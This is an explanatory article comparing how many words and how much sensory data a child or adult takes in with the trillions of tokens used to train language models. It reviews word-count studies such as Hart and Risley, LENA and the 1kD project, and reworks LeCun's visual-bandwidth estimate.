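# Human lifetime sensory and linguistic input as a guide to how much data AI needs

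## What is being compared when people say a child learns from less data than a machine?

People learn language from far fewer words than language models do. A child who speaks fluently at five has heard tens of millions of words. A leading language model, the kind of program that runs ChatGPT, trains on tens of trillions of tokens, where a token is a word or part of a word. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports a figure of 33 trillion for the leading open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. At the usual English rate of about three words to four tokens, that is about 25 trillion words, or several hundred thousand times as many as the child has heard.

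The usual statement of the comparison comes from *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (2023), by the Stanford psychologist Michael Frank, which puts the difference at "four or five orders of magnitude", or ten thousand to a hundred thousand times. The paper compares children with OpenAI's GPT-3, which trained on about 500 billion tokens, and DeepMind's Chinchilla, which trained on about a trillion. Training sets have since grown some thirtyfold, so the gap is wider now. *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026) gives 10 to 100 million words for a child in early development and 1 to 10 trillion for many current models, a ratio of anywhere from ten thousand to a million. The gap also depends on which human is chosen. Frank finds a gap of at least three orders of magnitude for a very well-read adult and up to five for a child.

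### How a language model learns

A program called a tokenizer first splits the text into tokens. Tokenizers differ, so the same text can yield somewhat different token counts. *Motif 3* (2026) reports that a multilingual model's training text came to 12.5 trillion tokens with the model's own tokenizer, and estimates that the same text would come to more than 15 trillion with any of the others compared.

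The next step is pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. The model takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training algorithm then slightly adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the token that did come next. Parameters are the numbers that determine the model's predictions, and the larger DeepSeek-V4 model has 1.6 trillion of them. The process repeats across the whole corpus. If the developers run the same corpus through again, each full pass is called an epoch.

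Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not trained on. If the model gives the correct next token a probability p, the score for that token is −ln p, and the loss is the average of these scores. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) tracks the loss of Pythia-160m, a small research model with 160 million parameters. After the equivalent of 3.2 million words, its loss was 11.0, about what guessing at random from its vocabulary of some fifty thousand tokens would give. After 3.2 billion words, its loss was 4.7, equivalent to choosing at random among roughly 110 equally likely tokens.

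A prior is whatever a learner brings to a task before seeing the data for it. It can come from evolution, an engineer, or earlier learning.

Data efficiency, also called sample efficiency, is how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) describes it as how much a learner must see in a domain before it can "operate fluently and competently" there.

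The data gap is the ratio between the amounts of data two learners receive, while data efficiency concerns how much a learner needs to reach a given result. DeepSeek used 33 trillion tokens because it wanted a system that writes software and answers graduate-level science questions, not because that was the least data that would produce the conversation of a five-year-old. Children may also receive more than they need. Some hear perhaps a tenth as many words as others, and Frank points out that they can still learn the rules of a new board game at school. The headline ratio of several hundred thousand therefore compares how much data the learners received, and does not by itself show how their learning abilities compare.

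### What a data-efficiency figure leaves open

Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, ran mostly on knowledge that its engineers had written in, so the small number of games it learned from doesn't show that it learned efficiently. François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) explains that developers can produce skill at a known task by supplying unlimited prior knowledge or unlimited training data, so skill alone doesn't measure how well a system learns. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills across a range of tasks, relative to its priors, its experience and how far the test departs from what it has seen before. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get similar practice at unfamiliar tasks, the more intelligent one ends up with more skill.

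A data-efficiency figure for a child or a machine is undefined until someone specifies the level of skill to be reached, what the learner knew beforehand, and what counts as data. For example, a father at the zoo points to a zebra and says "zebra" once, and the next day his three-year-old daughter finds the zebra in a picture book. The amount of data she needed to learn the word depends on how those three things are specified.

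Whether a child learns "zebra" from less data than a machine depends on what counts as learning it. A child may need to hear the word only once to pick the animal out of four pictures. Saying the word unprompted is harder, and explaining that a zebra is a wild African relative of the horse is harder still. A model trained only on text can easily give that explanation but cannot attempt the picture test, so it is not obvious which learner has got further. Frank allows that part of the measured gap may come from this sort of mismatch, since researchers often give language models complex reasoning problems and give children simple tasks with a lot of support.

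The amount of data needed also rises steeply with the target score. *Reading Without a Reader* reports Pythia-160m's scores on BLiMP, a test in which the model has to prefer the grammatical sentence in a pair, so guessing gets 50%. The model reached 60% after the equivalent of about 410 million words and 72% after 3.2 billion, so the extra twelve points took nearly eight times the data. Whether a change in the data helps can also depend on the test. *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* kept the training data at 100,000 words but drew those words from the recorded language of more and more children. The models got better at predicting new speech from the whole pool of children, but their scores on a grammar test called Zorro showed no clear trend.

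The girl at the zoo already knew horses and stripes, and she knew that a pointing adult probably means the animal and not the fence. The count of one example starts when her father pointed, so it leaves out the three years of listening and looking that she also needed.

A machine's data can also be counted in two ways. A trained model given a made-up word for an imaginary animal, with one sentence of explanation, will use the word sensibly in its reply. This is in-context learning, in which a model picks up something new from its prompt with no change to its parameters. The model needed one example if we count from the prompt, but trillions of tokens if we count from the start of training. The ratio of machine to child is therefore about one if we compare only the new lesson, and several hundred thousand if we compare whole histories. Either comparison is defensible if the writer says which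 it is. Comparing the girl's single zebra with the model's entire training is not defensible, though such comparisons are common. A familiar one sets the 20 hours a teenager takes to learn to drive against the millions of miles that self-driving firms collect. Patel uses this example too, but includes the teenager's 16 years of prior physical experience and still finds a difference of three to four orders of magnitude.

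It is also unclear which priors a fair comparison should equalize. Chollet would control for prior knowledge about the world, such as the expectation that objects hold together and persist, but not for priors about *how to learn*, because he considers those part of the ability being measured. He concedes that the line between the two kinds is partly subjective, and much of the disagreement over human data efficiency comes from people drawing it in different places.

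A single learner's rate can also change. *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (2026) compares vocabulary growth with the amount of language taken in. Children's word learning speeds up, so a four-year-old needs to hear less language to learn "zebra" than a one-year-old needs to learn "dog". Language models do not speed up in this way, even when trained on speech addressed to children. A ratio measured at the first hundred words would therefore differ from one measured at the first five thousand.

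The last of the three choices is what counts as data, and it can change the answer a lot. The father said one word, but the girl also watched the animal for several minutes, heard it, smelled it and followed his finger. Patel estimates that a person takes in about 200 million tokens of language between birth and adulthood. Including the other senses raises the estimate to tens or hundreds of billions, which shrinks the gap roughly a hundredfold before any difference in learning ability is considered. Whether sensory data can stand in for words is a separate dispute. Token counts also differ by around 20% between tokenizers, which is too little to matter by comparison.

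The comparison also needs a rule for counting repetition. A picture book that a child hears forty times can count as forty readings or as one book, and the same question arises when a model goes through a corpus for four epochs. DeepSeek's headline figure of 33 trillion tokens covers only pretraining. Later stages include training by trial and error, in which, Patel notes, a model may make hundreds or thousands of attempts at a problem that a student would practise once or twice.

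### Why forecasters care

For years developers improved their models largely by making them bigger and training them on more text, but the supply of human-written text is limited. In *Will we run out of data?*, a study from the research organisation Epoch AI, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimate the stock of usable public human text at around 300 trillion tokens, adjusted for quality and repeated passes. They projected that if trends continued, language models would use all of it between 2026 and 2032. DeepSeek-V4's corpus is already about a ninth that size.

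If better models always need more text, forecasters should expect this kind of progress to slow when text runs short. Human learning suggests that much less text might be enough, because every fluent speaker learned from a tiny fraction of the language a model receives. The revised version of *Will we run out of data?* (2022), the full paper behind the Epoch AI estimate, lists better data efficiency as one way for progress to continue after the text is used up, along with synthetic data and transfer from fields where data is plentiful. Frank, writing from psychology, similarly suggests that developers short of good text could look for learning strategies closer to human ones.

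The timing of a data shortage matters as well as its size, so a forecast that treats "running out of data" as one event on one date is incomplete. An essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes three phases in which a lack of data could slow progress. The first is the present period of scaling, which lasts until AI systems match humans at AI research. In the second, those systems rapidly improve AI software inside data centres. In the third, AI spreads through the economy and has to master thousands of trades, each with its own data, such as how to run the machines in a particular kind of factory. A learner with human data efficiency would need far less of that specialist data.

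### Floor, ceiling or poor guide

People draw three different conclusions from the human figure, and each is a claim about how much data a learner needs.

On the floor reading, no learner could manage with less data than a human uses. Machines may come to need less data than they do now, but never less than a human. On the ceiling reading, a good enough learner needs no more data than a human uses, because humans show that this amount can suffice, and it might need less. This reading does not imply that anyone knows how to build such a learner, or when they will. The two readings are compatible, and if both are true, the human amount is exactly the least that a good learner needs. On the third reading, the human figure is a poor guide. Humans and machines start with such different priors, receive such different data and end up with such different skills that the human figure sets no useful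 limit in either direction.

Many writers discuss data efficiency instead of the amount of data needed, which reverses upper and lower bounds. A more efficient learner needs less data, so a lower bound on efficiency is an upper bound on the data needed, and vice versa.

| Reading | Said of data | Said of efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | No learner can manage with less than a human uses | Human efficiency is the ceiling |
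| Ceiling | A good enough learner needs no more than a human uses | Human efficiency is the floor |
| Poor guide | The human amount sets no useful limit | Human efficiency sets no useful limit |

The founders of the start-up Flapping Airplanes want to make models 1,000 times more data-efficient. A February 2026 TechCrunch podcast episode, *This Sequoia-backed lab thinks the brain is 'the floor, not the ceiling'*, takes its title from their view that human ability is a minimum for AI to surpass. Applied to data, that is the ceiling reading, in which they expect machines to need less than people do. Their stated target is more modest, since a thousandth of DeepSeek-V4's corpus is 33 billion tokens, still more than a hundred times the language that Patel reckons a person takes in by adulthood. Chollet sees no reason in principle to treat human cognitive efficiency as an "upper bound". An upper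 bound on efficiency is a lower bound on data, so he is declining to assume the floor reading.

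## How many words does a person hear and read?

Nobody has counted every word a person hears and reads before adulthood. Researchers measure how many words a young child hears in an hour or a day, and people estimate a lifetime total by multiplying that rate by years. The measured rates differ severalfold, partly because families differ and partly because researchers counted different things.

### The 30 million word gap

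The best-known count is by Betty Hart and Todd Risley, who followed 42 families in Kansas and published their results in 1995. *The Power of Talk* (Gilkerson and Richards, 2009) describes their method. For one hour a month, a researcher visited each home and recorded what the parents and child said to each other, from when the child was seven months old until age three. The team recorded 1,318 hours of talk and took another six years to transcribe and code it.

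Parents with professional jobs spoke an average of 2,153 words an hour, working-class parents 1,251 and parents on welfare 616. Hart and Risley multiplied these rates by a 14-hour day, which gives about 30,000 words a day for a child of professionals and 8,600 for a child in a family on welfare. At those rates, the first child would hear 33 million words in three years and the second 9 million. By the age of four the difference would pass 30 million, and it became famous as the "30 million word gap".

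These totals are extrapolated from a small sample. The researchers heard about a quarter of one percent of each child's waking hours, and only six of the families were on welfare. The totals are also probably too high for all the families, because the researchers usually visited in the late afternoon or early evening, when families talk more, and parents may talk more when a researcher is present.

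All the children learned to talk, including those who heard the fewest words. But by age three, the children of professionals had used an average of 1,116 different words in the recordings, compared with 525 for children in families on welfare.

### Recording the whole day

*The Power of Talk* comes from the LENA Foundation, which makes a small recorder that a child wears in a chest pocket from morning to evening. LENA's software sorts the sound into types, such as a woman's voice, a man's voice, the child, a television and background noise. It then estimates the number of adult words from the consonants and vowels in the clear stretches of adult speech, without transcribing what people say.

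Between 2006 and 2009 the foundation collected 3,213 usable twelve-hour recordings from 329 English-speaking families around Denver. The children heard roughly 12,300 adult words in a twelve-hour day. The number was somewhat higher in the first few months of life and then stayed level until age four.

Scaled to 14 hours, the Denver average is about 14,400 words a day, fewer than the 17,500 that Hart and Risley gave for working-class families alone, even though the Denver count includes overheard speech and theirs does not. The most likely explanation is that families talked more than usual during Hart and Risley's hour-long recordings. Other researchers recorded 44 infants in both hour-long videos and daylong audio, and found two to four times as many nouns per minute in the videos.

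The gap between social groups was also smaller. In Denver, children whose mothers had finished college heard about four million more words by age four than children whose mothers had the least schooling. The gap reached 30 million only between the most talkative 2% of families and the least talkative 2%.

Differences between individual families are much larger than differences between groups. *The Natural Language Environment of 9-Month-Old Infants in Sweden* reports that 88 infants heard an average of 15,152 adult words in twelve hours, but one heard 2,720 and another 37,599. Some of that spread comes from the choice of day. In Denver, a family's word count on one day correlated only moderately with its count a month later, so a single recording doesn't reliably show how much a child hears over a year. *A Naturalistic Home Observational Approach to Preschoolers' Language, Cognition, and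 Behavior* reports that averages in earlier home studies ranged from 972 to 2,729 adult words an hour, with recordings lasting from ten minutes to twelve hours.

The automatic count also has errors. Gilkerson and Richards report an average error of 2% against human transcribers over 70 test hours, but noise can make the error larger for a single family. The software discards overlapping speech and leaves out other children, who do much of the talking in a big family. *The home language environment and early language ability in rural Southwestern China* notes that it also excludes words from televisions and other devices. That paper cites a correlation of 0.73 between LENA's counts and human counts in Mandarin, which is good enough to rank families but leaves room for error in the totals. LENA warns on its help page *Adult Words* that the absolute numbers may be less accurate in languages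 other than English.

The largest international comparison is *Everyday language input and production in 1,001 children from six continents* (Bergelson, Soderstrom and colleagues, 2023). It pooled more than 40,000 hours of LENA recordings of children between two months and four years old in 12 countries, including farming and foraging communities. The study counted adult vocalisations per hour rather than words. A vocalisation is a burst of speech of any length, so the counts can't be converted directly into a lifetime word total.

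Bergelson and colleagues found that children who heard more adult talk produced more speech themselves, about 27 extra vocalisations an hour for every 100 from adults. The mother's education, the child's sex and growing up with several languages did not significantly predict how much adults talked around the child. This is hard to reconcile with the Denver result, where college-educated families stood out. Bergelson and colleagues suggest that a link with social class probably exists but is weak, with a correlation of around 0.1. For the comparison with machines, it matters more that in any social class, a child in a very talkative family can hear two or three times as much talk as a typical child.

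### Does overheard speech count?

In 2019 the psychologist Douglas Sperry and colleagues challenged Hart and Risley's 30-million-word gap with recordings from five American communities. They counted the words the main caregiver spoke to the child, then added everyone else's speech to the child, then talk the child could overhear. Including this other speech raised the totals most in some of the poorer communities, where children often spend the day among several adults and older siblings. The recount did not reproduce the gap. Roberta Golinkoff and other defenders of the original work replied that young children learn mainly from speech addressed to them, and that Sperry's sample had no equivalent of Hart and Risley's professional families.

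Whether we count all the speech children hear or only the speech addressed to them matters even more outside industrial societies. Alejandrina Cristia and colleagues observed the Tsimane', who farm and forage in lowland Bolivia, and found that people spoke to children under four for less than a minute per daylight hour. Even at a brisk 150 words a minute, that is under 1,800 words in a twelve-hour day and under two million by the age of three. Marisa Casillas and colleagues found that people spoke to children for three to four minutes an hour in a Mayan village in Mexico and on Rossel Island in Papua New Guinea. Children in both places heard many times more speech between other people, and they began to talk at around the usual age.

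Two million words may not have been enough on their own, because these children also overheard years of conversation. It is unclear how much that helped them. Bergelson and colleagues note that some research ties vocabulary more closely to speech addressed to the child than to all the speech around the child. But they found that children who heard more adult talk in total also spoke more, and current software cannot reliably separate speech addressed to a child from speech the child overhears.

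Counting every word within a child's earshot allows a fairer comparison with language models than counting only speech addressed to the child, because a model's corpus includes every token it is trained on, even those it learns little from. Counting only addressed speech makes the child look several times more efficient, but it may be the better measure if children learn very little from overheard speech.

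### A thousand days in fifteen homes

*The First 1,000 Days (1kD) Project* (Raviv, Hasenfratz and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a direct count. The team, from Princeton University, put cameras and microphones in the living rooms, kitchens and playrooms of 15 American homes, recruited mainly in New Jersey, where 17 infants were growing up. They recorded for 12 to 14 hours a day between February 2022 and May 2025, with a median of 944 days per home.

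The project's headline figure of 1.18 million hours counts every device separately, and some homes had as many as 14 devices. The eight homes the team has fully analysed each have between about 4,800 and 12,300 hours of distinct time.

To turn this into a word count, the team had to find the minutes in which someone was speaking near the infant. A speech detector first picks out the minutes that contain any talk. For each room, the software selects the recording with the strongest speech signal, and the speech-recognition program WhisperX transcribes it. Separately, OpenAI's GPT-4o classifies one video frame per camera per minute by who is in view. The system smooths these classifications over neighbouring minutes, picks the room where the infant most probably was, and adds that room's transcript to the infant's record.

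*The Richness of Experience* (Raviv, Tsyhanov and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper, uses the recordings to train a program that learns words from speech. It reports roughly 6 to 27 million words per child, from between 495 and 990 days of recording. The child with the most words therefore heard an average of at least 27,000 per recorded day, not far below Hart and Risley's figure for professional families. The child with the fewest heard roughly 6,000 to 12,000 a day, depending on how many days that child's recordings cover. The Denver average of 12,300 falls between these extremes.

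Part of the difference between the children's totals comes from how long each family took part, but much of it is real. Two of the homes had about the same amount of recording, 10,925 and 10,183 hours. The first had 6,169 hours with speech near the infant, and the second had 2,631. (An "hour" here means sixty minutes in which anyone said anything, so a minute with a single sentence counts in full.)

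The machine transcripts behind these totals are rough. Raviv and colleagues checked them against human transcripts and found a word error rate of 0.51, which means about one wrong, missing or extra word for every two words in the human version. Two humans who transcribed the same audio disagreed almost as much, with a rate of 0.49, because so much household speech is faint or comes from the next room. The word counts are more reliable than the wording, with a correlation of 0.84 between machine and human counts.

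The system also selects too many minutes as having both the infant and speech. It finds 90% of the minutes that do, but only 76% of the minutes it selects are correct, so it selects about 18% more minutes than it should (0.90 / 0.76 ≈ 1.18). Television and other media play in the background of some recordings, and the steps the team describes do not separate those voices from live ones, whereas a LENA count would leave them out.

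Missed speech has the opposite effect, making the totals too low, and this effect is probably larger. The cameras switched off after dinner, and families could pause them. The system covered only some rooms, and recording usually stopped when a family travelled. The totals exclude anything a child heard in the car, at a grandparent's house or at daycare. A child who spends five days a week at daycare could easily hear as much speech there as at home. LENA's recorder has the advantage of going wherever the child goes, but most families used it for only one day a month.

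In the companion paper, Raviv and colleagues give rates of 2,670 to 3,806 words an hour for the eight homes, with a median of about 3,500. They calculated these rates only from twenty-minute stretches of continuous speech, so applying them to all 16 waking hours overstates how much a person hears. At the median rate, that would give 56,000 words a day and 370 million by the age of 18. For their own simulation, they assumed two hours of continuous speech a day for a young infant, rising to eight hours from the age of 14 months.

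The long recordings also show how much word frequencies vary from home to home. Raviv and colleagues compared how often each word occurred in the eight homes and in CHILDES, a public archive that combines transcripts from many research projects. On average, about half of the words had a similar frequency in at most four of the nine collections, even when a twofold difference counted as similar. A pool of short recordings from many families can therefore give a reasonable average for words per hour without matching the mix of words that any actual child hears.

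### From daily rates to adulthood

All of these recordings stop by about age four. Estimating a total for an 18-year-old from them therefore means applying a toddler's rate to at least 14 unmeasured years, in which the child goes to school, makes friends, watches videos and learns to read.

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel supposes that a person "hears and sees" about 2,000 words an hour. With 16 waking hours a day, that is 32,000 words a day and 210 million over 18 years. Patel rounds this to 200 million and calls them tokens, though 210 million words would be about 280 million tokens. The hourly rate is about double the Denver average and close to what Hart and Risley measured among professionals in a talkative hour. Young children are also awake for less than 16 hours a day. The figure is too high as an average for hearing alone, but it seems to include reading, and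 it is not absurd for an adult who talks and reads a lot.

The Denver rate gives a much lower total. At 12,300 words a day, a person hears 13 million words by the age of three, 54 million by 12 and 81 million by 18.

Frank's "soft upper bound" for speech is a million words a month, or 60 million by the age of five. His lower bound, for a child in an environment with little language, is 100,000 words a month, or 6 million by the age of five. Patel's figure for a typical person, 32,000 words a day, is almost exactly the same rate as Frank's upper bound.

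Reading can add many words, but only for people who read a lot. Frank imagines someone who reads two or three 100,000-word books a week, which adds more than 10 million words a year. After 10 to 15 years, a 20-year-old's total could reach 400 million words. Few people read at that pace. Someone who reads one such book a month adds 1.2 million words a year, less than the Denver children heard in four months. Schoolwork, messages and web pages would raise that figure by an unknown amount.

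### The ratio at each age

The number of words a person hears and reads can be compared with the size of an AI model's training corpus, which many developers keep secret but some publish. Meta reported about 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3 in 2024 and about 40 trillion for Llama 4 Scout in 2025, the latter including images and video as well as text. Alibaba reported 36 trillion for Qwen3, and DeepSeek's figure is 33 trillion.

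The table below compares corpora of 15 and 40 trillion tokens with three estimates of human input. The low estimate uses Frank's lower bound and no reading. The middle estimate uses the Denver rate plus one book a month from age eight. The high estimate uses Frank's upper bound plus 10 million words of reading a year from age eight. The token column uses a ratio of four tokens to three words.

| Age | Estimate | Words | Tokens | Ratio to 15 trillion | Ratio to 40 trillion |
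|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Low | 3.6 million | 4.8 million | 3.1 million | 8.3 million |
| 3 | Middle | 13 million | 18 million | 840,000 | 2.2 million |
| 3 | High | 36 million | 48 million | 310,000 | 830,000 |
| 12 | Low | 14 million | 19 million | 780,000 | 2.1 million |
| 12 | Middle | 59 million | 78 million | 190,000 | 510,000 |
| 12 | High | 184 million | 245 million | 61,000 | 160,000 |
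| 18 | Low | 22 million | 29 million | 520,000 | 1.4 million |
| 18 | Middle | 93 million | 124 million | 120,000 | 320,000 |
| 18 | High | 316 million | 421 million | 36,000 | 95,000 |

The rows for age three suit claims about learning to speak in sentences, and their middle ratio is around one or two million. A comparison with a model's general knowledge and reasoning should use the rows for age 18, where the middle ratio is between 100,000 and 300,000. Combining a toddler's ratio with an adult's abilities exaggerates the gap about sevenfold. The age-three rows are also better measured, since they need almost no extrapolation beyond the ages in the recordings.

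Published ratios of AI training data to human language input range from ten thousand to a million, mainly because they use different corpora. A corpus of 40 trillion tokens is 40 to 80 times the size of those in Frank's comparison. This changes the ratio more than the choice of age or the estimate of human input does. Counting input up to age 18 instead of age three cuts the ratio by a factor of six to nine, and using the high estimate of input instead of the low one cuts it by a factor of 10 to 15. Treating words as tokens changes the ratio by only a third.

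The lowest published ratio divides a small corpus by a high estimate of a child's words, and the highest divides a large corpus by a low estimate. Patel's "close to a million fold" is a ratio for adults and depends on an assumption about corpora that developers have not disclosed. For a person who takes in 200 million tokens, a ratio of a million would require a corpus of 200 trillion tokens, five times the largest figure in the table. The published corpora give ratios of 75,000 to 200,000 for the same person.

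## Does what children see and feel make up for the missing words?

By age 12, a typical child has taken in about 60 million words. The child has also spent about 55,000 waking hours looking at things, handling them and moving among them. If that experience teaches children what a language model can learn only from text, comparing word counts exaggerates the difference in how much data the two learn from.

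Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has made the best-known version of this argument. In episode 416 of the Lex Fridman Podcast (2024), he said that a four-year-old has received about fifty times as much data through the eyes as the largest language models receive as text. He concluded that people get most of their knowledge from observing the world and acting in it.

### LeCun's calculation

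LeCun's slides for a talk at Harvard the same year give the full sum. A person's two optic nerves contain about 2 million fibres, and LeCun supposes that each carries 10 bytes a second. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 57.6 million seconds, so:

2 million fibres × 10 bytes a second × 57.6 million seconds ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes

That is 1,150 terabytes (a terabyte is a trillion bytes). For the language model, LeCun counted 10 trillion tokens at two bytes each, or 20 terabytes. The child's total is 57 times as large.

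*Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reworks this sum in an appendix. Its largest correction is to the rate per fibre, and it relies on an experiment by Koch, McLean and colleagues (2006), in *How Much the Eye Tells the Brain*. They showed films of natural scenes to guinea-pig retinas and recorded the electrical spikes that the output cells would normally send to the brain. They played each film 60 to 100 times. If a cell fires differently when the film is the same, the difference is noise, so they could calculate:

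information rate = total entropy − noise entropy

Entropy here measures, in bits, how varied the spike patterns are. The average rate per cell ranged from 6 to 13 bits a second, depending on the cell type. Koch and colleagues multiplied these rates by the number of cells of each type and got 875,000 bits a second for the guinea pig's 100,000 or so fibres. A human retina has about ten times as many fibres, which gives roughly 10 million bits a second. That is about 10 *bits* a second per fibre, whereas LeCun assumed 10 *bytes*, or 80 bits.

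The next correction is for having two eyes, which see mostly the same scene. The LessWrong post therefore multiplies one eye's output by 1.2 instead of 2, which gives 12 million bits a second. Over LeCun's 16,000 hours, that comes to 86 terabytes, about a thirteenth of the original figure. By age 12, after 200 million waking seconds, the post's total is about 300 terabytes.

Text corpora have also grown since 2024. The post uses Llama 4 Scout's 40 trillion training tokens, which take up 80 terabytes at two bytes each. By that measure, the 12-year-old has received about four times as much data as the model, and the four-year-old has received roughly the same amount as the model.

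LeCun's estimates have changed in the same direction. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* (2026) reports a talk in which he put all the text on the internet at about 10¹⁴ bytes and a four-year-old's visual input at about the same. His estimate for the child was a tenth of what it had been two years earlier, and his estimate for text was five times as large.

The corrected rate is still uncertain, because Koch and colleagues did not measure human eyes. *Awake responses suggest inefficient dense coding in the mouse retina* supports their figure, with a median of 7.5 bits a second per cell in awake mice. But *Artificial Visual Information Produced by Retinal Prostheses* lists other experiments with results ranging from about 2 bits a second, in rabbits shown flashing spots, to 21 in guinea pigs. Those rates would put the 12-year-old's total between about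 55 and 630 terabytes.

*On the efficiency of human intelligence* (2023) calculated how much data a child would have to take in each second to match Llama 65B, a Meta model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. A three-year-old who is awake for 12 hours a day would need 474,000 bits a second. For a corpus of 40 trillion tokens, the same calculation gives 13.5 million bits a second, slightly more than the corrected estimate for both eyes.

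### Raw, compressed and useful information

So far, these sums have mostly counted raw information, which is the number of bits in a recording, including redundant ones. Compressed information is the smallest number of bits needed to rebuild the recording. English is so predictable that each letter adds only about one bit, so a four-letter token carries about 4 bits, although a computer may use 16 to store it. On this measure, the 40-trillion-token corpus shrinks from 80 terabytes to 20, and the 12-year-old's lead grows to about 15 to one. The LessWrong post gives this as its best guess and suggests that hearing, touch and the other senses might double that ratio.

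The 15-to-one ratio probably overstates the child's visual input relative to the text, because the text is compressed much more thoroughly. Koch and colleagues' method removes noise and some of the predictability in each cell's firing over a few hundredths of a second. It doesn't remove the overlap between neighbouring cells' signals, or account for a kitchen looking much the same as it did a minute ago. Nobody knows how small a child's visual experience would become if it were compressed as well as text.

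Useful information, the part that helps with a particular task, can be a tiny fraction of the compressed total. A television tuned to static produces a picture that is almost impossible to compress, and a child could watch it all day and learn nothing. When the girl at the zoo learned the word "zebra", her optic nerves would have carried about 2 billion bits in three minutes of watching. To pick the zebra out of four pictures the next day, she needs two bits, because two yes-or-no answers are enough to choose among four things. Most of the 2 billion bits described the grass, the fence and the exact position of the animal's legs, though some may have helped with things she will learn later.

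The signal also shrinks on its way through the brain. *The restless brain*, a review of research on the brain's spontaneous activity, estimates that roughly 10 billion bits a second arrive at the retina, a million leave it and 10,000 reach the layer of the visual cortex that receives input from the eyes. It puts conscious awareness at an estimated 100 bits a second or less. Its figure for the retina's output is a tenth of the one based on Koch and colleagues.

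*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) compares the rate at which the senses take in information with the rate at which people act on it. It estimates that the 6 million cone cells in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits a second. A skilled typist types 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second, which at one bit a character is 10 bits a second. Someone who memorises a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded takes in 65 bits in about 5.5 seconds, or 12 bits a second. The paper's other examples range from about 5 to 50 bits a second, and it takes 10 as a typical figure. Someone who absorbed 10 bits a second for a hundred years without sleeping would collect less than 4 gigabytes.

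This rate counts only what changes the outcome of a task. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) points out that pressing a different key counts as information, while pressing the same key slightly harder does not. In a 2025 reply, the neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski objected that the tasks on the list are mostly slow and deliberate. People also have to stay upright, walk over rough ground and adjust their grip on a slipping cup, which takes a lot of fast sensory information that they never notice. In a comparison with language models, this objection matters more for how people learn to move than for how they learn facts and words.

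Zheng and Meister also consider whether the brain might learn a lot through the eyes without our noticing. They think not, and give the example of kittens raised among vertical stripes, whose visual systems adapted to seeing lines within a range of 40 degrees instead of the usual 180. Describing that change takes only log₂(180/40), or about two bits. But the change reflects just one simple statistic about the world. Learning to recognise a cup from any angle, even when it is half hidden, may require much more information, unless evolution has already supplied most of it.

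### What people keep

In 1986, the psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated how much information people retain by testing how much they remembered of what they had read or seen, and allowing for forgetting. Several methods gave totals of around a billion bits for an adult, or 125 megabytes.

In 2019, Francis Mollica and Steven Piantadosi made a similar estimate for language alone. They added up the bits needed to specify the sounds of English, its syntax, and the forms, meanings and frequencies of about 40,000 words. Their best guess was 12.5 million bits, or about 1.5 megabytes. Word meanings accounted for about 12 million of those bits, and syntax for less than a thousand. The figure for meanings is very rough, and the total could be from under one million to about 40 million bits.

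The table puts these estimates in order of size, with a text corpus and the words a child receives for comparison.

| What is counted | Basis | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Cone cells of one eye, to age 12 | 1.6 billion bits a second | 40,000 terabytes |
| Optic nerves to age 12, LeCun's rate | 160 million bits a second | 4,000 terabytes |
| Optic nerves to age 12, guinea-pig rate | 12 million bits a second | 300 terabytes |
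| Text corpus of 40 trillion tokens | 4 bits a token | 20 terabytes |
| Input layer of the visual cortex, to age 12 | 10,000 bits a second | 250 gigabytes |
| Information acted on, to age 12 | 10 bits a second | 250 megabytes |
| An adult's long-term memory | 1 billion bits | 125 megabytes |
| Words heard and read, to age 12 | 78 million tokens at 4 bits | 39 megabytes |
| An adult's knowledge of English | 12.5 million bits | 1.5 megabytes |

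The answer depends on what we count. The child receives 2,000 times as much data as the machine if we count signals in the cone cells, but only 1/80,000 as much if we count information acted on. Patel's estimate of tens or hundreds of billions of tokens for all the senses falls between these extremes. At 4 bits a token, the optic-nerve rate estimated from guinea pigs would give 600 trillion tokens by age 12, so Patel is in effect discounting most of what the optic nerves carry.

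The figures for memory and knowledge of English are estimates of what a person retains after learning, so they should be compared with what a model stores in its parameters, not with the size of its training corpus. Even at one bit per parameter, the larger DeepSeek-V4 model could store 200 gigabytes, 1,600 times Landauer's estimate for a person.

By age 18, a person has received about 93 million words, at the middle estimate. Those words contain about 500 million bits of information, forty times what Mollica and Piantadosi think a speaker needs to retain about English. So the senses don't obviously need to make up for a shortfall in the amount of information. They could still matter because they supply something that words lack, such as what a zebra looks like, or because they make the words easier to learn from.

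### Children who cannot see

Comparing blind and sighted people can show whether the visual stream helps with language, which bit counts can't do. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, raised this in a comment on the LessWrong post, estimating from memory that vision supplies more than 99% of the sensory data that reaches the brain. Yet people born blind are about as capable as sighted people, except at tasks that depend directly on sight. If Byrnes's percentage is right, a blind 12-year-old has received around 3 terabytes of sensory data instead of 300, less than the 20 terabytes in the compressed text corpus.

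Blindness slows the start of language. Erin Campbell, Marisa Casillas and Elika Bergelson (2024) compared the vocabularies of 40 children born blind with those of more than 6,500 sighted children, using word lists that parents filled in. The blind children were about half a year behind on average, with wide variation, but they used much the same kinds of words, in the same proportions of nouns and verbs and of concrete and abstract words. Bergelson's group also compared home recordings and found that blind and sighted children heard similar amounts of speech, so the blind children were not making up for the missing visual input with extra words.

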